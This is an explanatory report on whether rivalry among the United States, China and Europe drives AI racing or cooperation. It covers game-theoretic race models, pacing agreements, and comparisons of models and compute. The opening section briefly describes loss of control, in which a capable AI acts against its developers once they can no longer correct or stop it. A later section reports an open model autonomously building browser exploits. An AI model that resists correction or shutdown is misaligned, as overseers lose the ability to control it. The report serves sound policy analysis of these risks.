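# Whether great-power rivalry drives AI racing or cooperation among the United States, China and Europe

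## What does it mean for great powers to race or cooperate on AI?

The United States, China and Europe compete to build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments expect it to affect economic growth and military strength, and each worries about depending on a rival for it. They also face common dangers. Criminals anywhere can use a capable model to break into computer networks, and a very capable system might act against its developers' interests when they can no longer correct or stop it, which researchers call loss of control. These dangers give governments reasons to take care, and sometimes to negotiate with their rivals, even though the rivalry gives them reasons to hurry.

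Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train them on huge quantities of text, images and computer code. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips that fill whole data centres. Some companies aim to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since September 2026, US officials have also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so when they use the term they may not mean AI that surpasses people.

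### Racing, care and cooperation

A state races on AI when it develops the technology faster or less carefully than it would if it did not fear being overtaken. A government may also hurry because it wants new medicines or higher productivity, so fast development is not necessarily a race. Analysts cannot directly observe how much of the hurry is due to rivalry, so they have to infer it from what officials say and from which precautions companies drop when a competitor gets close.

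Careful development means building AI with testing, safety research, security and staged release, and accepting the time and money these take. Staged release means giving a new model to a few users before everyone else. Restraint goes further, and means that a state or company chooses to pause or slow development when faster progress is possible. A country that slows down only because it cannot buy enough chips is not showing restraint. Pacing is a form of restraint that slows development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up.

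Cooperation covers any coordinated step that lowers shared risk, from exchanging warnings to agreeing on limits to AI development. Warning another country about a dangerous flaw takes little sacrifice and hardly any trust. But a limit on training hurts whoever keeps it if the other side cheats, so governments will want verification, a way to check that the other side is complying.

Rivalry and cooperation come in degrees. Two states can compete for every sale and still warn each other of accidents, and rivals also trade in the goods they compete over. In July 2025 the United States again let Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, sell its H20 chip to China, and China eased its limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. Emmie Hine, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, attributes the deal to mutual dependence.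 She notes that China processes about 90 percent of rare earths, and Nvidia has 92 percent of the market for the processors on which most AI runs. In December 2025 President Trump also allowed Nvidia to sell the stronger H200 to China for a 25 percent fee on sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those who accused him of "selling out" national security. Neither deal was meant to lower a risk from AI, so neither counts as cooperation in the sense above. But they show that neither side treats every gain to the other as its own loss.

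### Who acts

Statements about what "China" or "the United States" does obscure the different roles of governments and companies. Governments set rules, spend public money and impose export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, equipment or technology abroad. Companies build the models and usually decide when to release them. Some company decisions amount to foreign policy, such as the decision by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to shut Chinese users out of the company's GPT models.

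Governments also have less control over companies than the location of headquarters suggests. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes two links between a country and an activity: a company headquartered there may control the activity, or the activity may take place on the country's soil under foreign ownership. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain mapped in the report, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Neither link alone gives the government control, so the value of a government's promise of restraint depends on its power over the companies that would have to slow down.

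"Europe" here means the European Union (EU), its member states and the United Kingdom, which do not act as a single power. The EU makes common rules for its market, member states control their own armies and most public spending, and the United Kingdom has made its own AI policy since it left the EU.

### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up racing even if neither wants to attack the other. Steps that one state takes to protect itself can make another less safe and provoke a response, a problem the political scientist John Herz named the "security dilemma" in 1950. No world government can protect a state from its neighbours, and no state can be sure of another's present or future intentions. Each therefore prepares for the worst, and neither can tell whether the other's preparations are only defensive.

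The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when the means of attack and defence look alike. AI's offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help the owner fix them or an intruder exploit them. In satellite images, a data centre that trains medical software looks much like one that trains cyberweapons.

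Chip policy may already follow the pattern of a security dilemma. Washington limits exports to protect its own position, the limits give Beijing a reason to build up Chinese chipmakers, and their growth gives Washington a reason to tighten the limits. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) calls export controls a centrepiece of US AI policy. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, published an ambitious plan for new chips in 2025 and showed an accelerated version in September 2026. The timing fits a security dilemma but does not prove one, because China had commercial reasons to want its own chips regardless of the controls.

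### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show exactly where fear matters. In a two-state model, A and B each choose once between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell shows how good the result is for each state, with A's number first. A pair of choices is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

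In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B because the payoffs are symmetrical. The only stable outcome is that both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer to show restraint and get 3 each.

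A would gain two points by racing even if it knew for certain that B would hold back, so the result does not depend on fear. Promises and even perfect inspection would not change A's choice by themselves; the payoffs have to change. If racing carried a penalty of more than two points, such as lost trade, racing alone would bring less than 3 and a joint race less than 0, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Inspection would help enforce the penalty by detecting breaches.

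The payoffs also change if there is less to win. The winner's advantage is how much better off a state is if it reaches a powerful technology before its rival than if its rival gets there first. In the table it is five points, the difference between racing alone and being left behind. Suppose racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because a hasty winner might lose control of what it has built, and joint restraint is worth 5, because both sides then enjoy the technology safely. The result is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only because it fears the other will race.

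| Trust dilemma | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now gets 5 by holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A still gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A's best move is to copy B. The stable outcomes are joint restraint, with 5 each, and a joint race, with 1 each. Two states that are both racing can stay stuck, since neither gains by stopping alone.

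They lack assurance about each other, and one can calculate how much they need. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will show restraint. Restraint then brings A an average of 5*p*, and racing brings 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better once *p* exceeds one third. This threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If A gets −10 instead of 0 when it holds back and B races, A needs to be about 85 percent sure of B's restraint before it holds back. Two governments that sincerely prefer restraint may therefore race anyway, and in that case inspections and open communication can be enough to stop them.

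Researchers disagree about which table describes AI. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, choose the stag hunt because of the kind of good that AI is. They argue that in a true race, only one party can enjoy the prize and neither can easily keep it from the other. AI models have the opposite properties. An owner can refuse access, as OpenAI did, but one country's use of a model doesn't prevent another from using it, and anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek gives away. The "stag" that the two powers could catch together consists partly of commercial gains and partly of avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

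That argument works well for the AI products people use today, but it is weaker for technology that might give its first owner a military edge. Whether a game is a stag hunt depends on how the players rank the outcomes, and a government that expects a decisive advantage from being first will rank racing alone at the top, even if today's models circulate freely. Babic and Wong cite people who talk this way, including Trump and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has called export controls essential to winning. The disagreement is largely about the size of the winner's advantage. There is also the question of whether Washington and Beijing are pursuing the same goal. Formal race models refine the two tables by letting each side choose how much safety to give up.

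### Where the three stand

American companies have the best models, and Chinese companies are a few months behind, though the exact gap depends on how it is measured. Many comparisons use open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and modify, because the strongest of these are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its combined score on many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew only because 29 days passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

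Kimi had looked even closer at its launch in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on another index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Seventeen days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Raschka's ranking. A single new model can change the measured gap by weeks, which is a reason to prefer averages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. All these figures exclude unreleased models, so the actual American lead could be longer.

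The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older Chinese models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A lag of half a year gives little protection. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help.

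The gap in compute is far wider. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* and puts the American lead in models at six to nine months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the compute advantage at nine to one.

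Individual data centres show the same imbalance. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used the number and size of the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips they used. They put the campus's capacity at about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or about 3 to 12 percent. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei's main chip has about three quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips have two and a half times the performance of an H100. Cottier and Bye attribute this difference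 to export controls, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

The contest looks close when measured by models, where the lead is some months, but lopsided when measured by compute, where the lead is seven to one. Parrack considers compute the better guide to the future. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. If that is right, China's position is weaker than its models suggest. So far, though, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leading models with a small fraction of the chips.

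Europe builds much less AI than the United States but uses it about as much. According to the EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), the EU has 5.1 percent of the world's AI compute and the United Kingdom has 1.2 percent. The EU had 0.06 large AI models per million people in 2025, against 0.65 in the United States, and its private investment in AI, as a share of the economy, was about a twentieth of the American level. The share of individuals who use generative AI is slightly higher in the EU than in the United States, and about as many businesses have adopted AI. European governments therefore oversee a large market for a technology that companies elsewhere mostly build.

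## When does a race make rivals cut back on safety?

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma give each state only two options, restraint or racing. But a state that has joined a race still has to decide how careful to be, such as how long to test a new AI system or whether a worrying result justifies a delay. Economists and political scientists have modelled this decision for more than a decade. In their models, states take more risks when losing would hurt them more. The models differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, and on whether it helps if rivals know each other's progress.

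### What a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

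A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0, a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the winner's advantage as a fraction of the difference in value between success and disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by *D* and picks a safety level *s*. If the laggard accepts second place, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the laggard gets (1 − *e*)*s* on average. If the laggard cuts its own precautions to overtake, it has to make up the gap *D*, so its safety level must be slightly below *s* − *D*, which is also roughly what it gets on average. Overtaking is better for the laggard if *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

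The leader's best choice is a safety level of *D*/*e*, the highest at which it still wins the race, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. A lower level would add risk without helping it win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. The laggard gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 by staying behind and no more than that by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the laggard would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.35 by overtaking. With the same lead, enmity of 1 lowers the leader's safety level to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster to 75 percent, while enmity of 0.25 would let the leader take every precaution. If neither team has a lead, neither takes any precautions.

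The formula also implies that a worse disaster makes teams more careful. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state, losing to a successful rival 50, and a disaster 0. Enmity is then 50/100, or 0.5. If the disaster is worth −100 instead, the gap between winning and losing is still 50, but the gap between winning and disaster grows to 200. Enmity falls to 0.25, and a lead of 0.25 is enough for complete safety.

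*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the timing of deployment. A shared disaster hurts a state just as much if its rival causes it, so the harm cancels out of the decision and does not deter racing, however large it is. The two results differ because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's precautions change the odds of disaster. Fear of disaster restrains a government that believes its precautions matter, but does little to restrain one that expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway.

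### More rivals, and knowing more about them

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit. When the limit is high, capability usually decides the race. When it is close to 0, a team can gain far more by cutting back on safety than by being more capable, so all teams drop their precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with an upper limit of 2.

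| Race | Teams know no one's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare. If everyone's capability is public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often.

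Both patterns have exceptions. Public capabilities can be safer than private ones if skill matters little and enmity is moderate. With two teams, an upper limit of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when they are private. Extra teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, since a weak team is then less likely to come first. At an upper limit of 10 and enmity of 1, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. The United States and China fall between the last two columns, because anyone can test a released model but unreleased ones are secret.

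Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger, but for a different reason. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. As more firms join, each shifts spending toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

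Once enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out would suffer from the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. On this account, company leaders who warn of disaster while building the technology may be sincere. They may want rules that bind everyone so that they can slow down too.

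The same threshold matters for policies that limit compute or other resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work while racing, but it makes catastrophe more likely when there are many. A limit on resources could therefore make AGI less safe in a race between two or three developers, which resembles the situation of the leading powers more than a crowded market does.

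### When the better team can lose

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, but research also depends on luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) therefore have a higher score improve a state's odds of winning without guaranteeing a win. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.25 higher wins 56 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 92 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches *D*/*e*, as in the older model, which is the extreme case of theirs.

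Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck has less effect on who wins. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so states mostly don't do it. Decisiveness also determines whether making capabilities public helps. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut precautions sharply. In one simulation with enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public reduces the risk when decisiveness is below about 6 and increases it above that.

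Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI better, since several companies run frontier models at the same time. If a losing state's tests are dangerous too, each state's care partly benefits its rival, so each has less reason to be careful and the overall risk goes up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind and hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible disclosure might have prevented the race. The atomic bomb shows the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged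 from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States spent heavily on the project. It tested the bomb in 1945, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

These cases are consistent with the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile case also fits the model awkwardly, since a country can build many missiles quickly without building them carelessly.

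### Safety gains spent on riskier deployment

Making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show this in *Safety Not Guaranteed* with a model in which two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait and learn more, though its rival may win in the meantime. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it least. The state can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

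In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Two evenly matched states use only the weaker version if the most powerful one has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that chance from 21 to 16 percent, both states switch to the most powerful version, and the risk of each deployment rises from 5 to 16 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It occurs even though they assume that the states settle on the least dangerous of the stable outcomes.

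They think autonomous weapons may be an example. Major militaries have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement could convince governments that the weapons are safe enough to use even though a serious risk remains.

States cannot offset a safety gain by switching to a more powerful, riskier version if they are already deploying the most powerful one they have, so every further improvement lowers the danger. More hostile states are more likely to be in this position because they hold back less to begin with. Safety research therefore has the clearest benefit between bitter rivals, while between milder rivals it may have to make the technology much safer before the overall risk falls. In the example, the danger of the most powerful version would have to fall to about 5 percent before each attempt was as safe as it had been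 before the research.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making the weaker version safer so that states prefer it. That advice is hard to follow because nobody can measure the threshold for a real technology. The argument is a good reason to ask what a developer will do with the extra safety, but it does little to justify withholding any particular finding.

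Their other main result is an exception to the *D*/*e* rule, under which a race always gets more dangerous as the laggard catches up. In their model, the rule holds if enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, because the laggard then waits. But a hostile laggard with a decent chance of success will gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the risk falls. Chinese companies are months behind the American leaders, so China could be such a laggard, but only if Beijing sees an American victory as close to catastrophic.

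### What rewards careful developers

All these models treat care as a cost. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, ask what a company gains from it. They note that in most industries customers pay more for safer products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators punish carelessness. They argue that all these incentives are weaker in AI. Customers can hardly judge the safety of a complex model. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. It is also often unclear who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

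"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four correspond to the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma: a large gain if everyone is careful, a small loss for a careful company whose rivals are careless, a small gain for a careless company whose rivals are careful, and a large loss if everyone is careless. The fifth is trust, which helps only once the other four have turned the game into a trust dilemma, where each company prefers to be careful if it expects its rivals to be.

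More recently, researchers have disagreed about whether the market will do this by itself. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are pessimistic. They argue that using AI to do a task keeps getting cheaper, while checking the result takes scarce human time. A company that skips the check keeps the savings, and others bear much of the risk. They want liability rules that make companies pay for rare but severe failures. They also expect the market to reward care directly, by giving an advantage to companies that can verify and insure their AI's work.

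Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition already encourages safety. The pressure to release new models, he says, has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend. If he is right, the race models are wrong to assume that every gain in safety reduces performance. His argument is most convincing for faults that customers notice, such as ignoring instructions. Developers lose few sales over a fault that lets a stranger attack a hospital, or over one that will appear only in much more capable systems. The trade-off in the race models applies best to precautions against dangers like these.

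### Games with human players

Real people may not behave like the calculating players in these models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and had them race in pairs, each playing a technology company. In every round a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose all the earnings from the race. For a player who always chose it, the chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

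In the main analysis of 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were about twice as high if the rival had just made one. The rival's behaviour mattered more than the maximum risk or a player's general attitude to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their attitude to risk would make a difference, but neither prediction held.

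The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, has weaker support because its statistical significance depended on which other variables the analysis included. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm the patterns. An unsafe winner risked only its own earnings, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

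Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, studied a much richer game called Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments, including the United States and China, and companies developing radically transformative AI. They draw on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies typically assured governments that safety came first but often gave it low priority internally. Rival blocs usually formed along national lines, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required coordination. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, but usually only after governments intervened, and deception was common even then.

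The evidence for these patterns is thin. It consists of what the game's three lead facilitators, who also co-wrote the paper, recalled to an independent interviewer. Their list of twelve recurring patterns uses words like "often" and "generally" instead of counts. The game's designers also built it to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it can't show how likely a race is. It is more useful for finding moves that none of the formal models above include, such as a losing state attacking the winner or a company misleading its own government.

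### Where states differ from the players in the models

Each team in these models chooses its own safety level, but governments have less control because companies largely decide how much testing to do. The models also assume that everyone knows how likely a disaster is at each safety level. No government knows this for frontier AI, so two governments with the same interests could choose very different precautions because one takes the danger less seriously.

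Most of the models also assume that the race has a finish line. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI has one. Companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and a latecomer can sometimes do better than the pioneer by learning from its research. Losing one round would then do a company less harm, which corresponds to lower enmity in the models. But companies would still be tempted to hurry when the gap between them is small.

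These models hold enmity fixed, whereas real governments react to what their rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than governments think. If racing also makes the rivals more hostile, the added enmity can cancel the benefit of a larger lead. A state that doubles its lead from 0.125 to 0.25 gains no room for safety if enmity also doubles from 0.5 to 1, because *D*/*e* stays at 0.25.

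Europe hardly appears in these models. It builds few frontier AI systems, so it would have little say over the winner's precautions, but it would still suffer from a disaster. Stafford and colleagues consider whether outside powers should help a dangerous laggard catch up or help the leader pull away. They think reducing the enmity between the rivals may work better, for instance through institutions that build trust.

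Rivalry is also only one reason for haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates it from two others: developers value early benefits more than later ones, and part of the danger they create falls on other people. A developer without rivals would still have those two reasons to move too fast, but it could stop whenever it liked. Most race models do not give their players that option, although in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) the leading firm can pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

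## When is restraint in a state's own interest?

A state benefits from holding back if it values avoiding the danger more than the progress it gives up. The rival's response also matters, because a state loses much less by pausing if its rival pauses too than if the rival uses the time to get ahead. In some recent models, the players can choose to pause or slow down. These models can be used to work out how dangerous AI has to be before restraint benefits a state, and what each side has to know about the other.

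### A race that either side can slow

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, describes two firms that can change speed at any time. They wrote it after Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, and ask whether firms that care only about profit could do this without a government forcing them.

Each firm picks a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, and this progress sets a safety threshold. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused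 it. If AI is already above the threshold when firms pause, it stays dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *a* and shrinks with its rival's at a rate *b*. Because *a* is larger than *b*, both firms gain when they advance equally. Pacing means both firms advance at speed *g*, the same speed as safety.

Suppose the hazard has the same value *h* everywhere above the threshold, and the two firms start level with each other and with safety. If both race, their profits grow at the rate *a* − *b*, but the risk of losing everything subtracts *h* from that rate. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*a* − *b*), and there is no risk. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing if *g*(*a* − *b*) ≥ *a* − *b* − *h*, which simplifies to *h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

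With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.6, the hazard has to reach 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If time is measured in years, that is about an 11 percent chance of disaster each year. The rate at which the firms discount future profits does not affect this comparison.

### Why the better outcome may not hold

Pacing can be unstable even when both firms would earn more from it. The table shows what each firm would earn if both had to choose one speed forever, with a hazard of 0.16 and a discount rate of 0.4. The values are multiples of a firm's initial profit per unit of time, with A's first.

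| Hazard of 0.16 | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.2, 5.6 |
| **A races** | 5.6, 2.2 | 3.8, 3.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the firms can avoid racing because they can watch each other and react. If A speeds up and B immediately does the same, A gets about 3.8, which is less than both the 5.6 it would get if B didn't react and the 4.5 it had before. Both firms can therefore keep pacing if each will race forever once the other speeds up.

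The same reasoning can keep two rival firms racing. If both slow from full speed to 0.6, each loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 in growth from its own progress but regains 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 because its rival has also slowed, for a net loss of 0.12. A firm that slows alone loses the full 0.20. When the hazard is between 0.12 and 0.20, a firm therefore does best to pace if its rival is pacing and will react to a breach, and to race if its rival will race regardless.

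*Cooperating against Catastrophe* identifies three ranges of hazard, assuming that firms respond only to current capabilities and safety. With these numbers, racing is stable and lasting pacing is impossible when the hazard is below 0.12. From 0.12 to 0.20, both racing and pacing are stable. Above 0.20, pacing is stable but endless racing is not, because a firm slightly ahead would gain by slowing to the safe speed for a while even if its rival kept racing.

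Faster safety research favours pacing because states give up less growth by matching its speed. If *g* rises to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.06 and 0.10. Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, find that a safety gain can tempt states to deploy something riskier.

If two equally capable firms are already above the threshold, they face the hazard throughout a pause and also give up growth. With a hazard of 0.16, they race unless safety will catch up within about half a unit of time. Pacing is therefore easier to agree on before AI is far ahead of safety.

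A firm in the lead has more to give up under the pacing strategy, because it must hold at the safe speed while the follower races until the two are level. At a hazard of 0.16, the leader accepts this only if its lead is below about 1.1, the distance a racing firm covers in 1.1 units of time. With a larger lead it prefers to keep racing, whereas in the older corner-cutting models a lead gives the leader room for safety. For the United States, this kind of pacing would mean letting China catch up.

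### What rivals cannot see

All this assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, but AI companies have models they have not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a version in which new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment and produce profits and risk only once deployed. A firm that breaks the pattern can then race without its rival noticing. Once the rival finds out and races too, both move at full speed, so the rival never catches up.

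Secrecy undermines pacing most when the danger is real but moderate. As the danger grows, pacing can survive a longer delay in detecting racing. With the same numbers as before, it survives a delay of only about 0.6 units of time at a hazard of 0.13, 2.9 at 0.16, and 8.6 at 0.19. At 0.20 or more, it survives any delay, since a firm would gain nothing by racing even if nobody ever noticed.

Firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research. The paper suggests METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. The United States and China have no evaluator that both would trust inside their laboratories. How states might check each other is a separate and difficult subject.

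However, knowing more about a rival does not always help. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did, but Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and studies firms that can stop only once, and permanently. Each firm also fears that its rival may be one that never stops.

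The firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster detection makes stopping first safer, but it also weakens an agreed date, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop. In one example, the hazard is very high and a firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. An agreed date can still work there if firms take more than 2.3 units of time, on average, to notice that a rival has stopped. If they take between 0.6 and 2.3 units, the only stable outcome is to race until disaster. Below 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring can therefore do harm if it is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile. States that could restart a paused programme would risk less by stopping first, so the problem should be milder for them.

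### From firms to states

Both papers are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest the results may also apply to the United States and China. In one respect the models suit states better than firms, because no court can make a great power keep a promise, and pacing in these models requires no enforcement beyond the rival's ability to respond.

States also have more to lose from a disaster than firms do. A firm would lose its future profits, while a government would also have to consider the deaths of its citizens. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing is easier to sustain if the players care about such losses.

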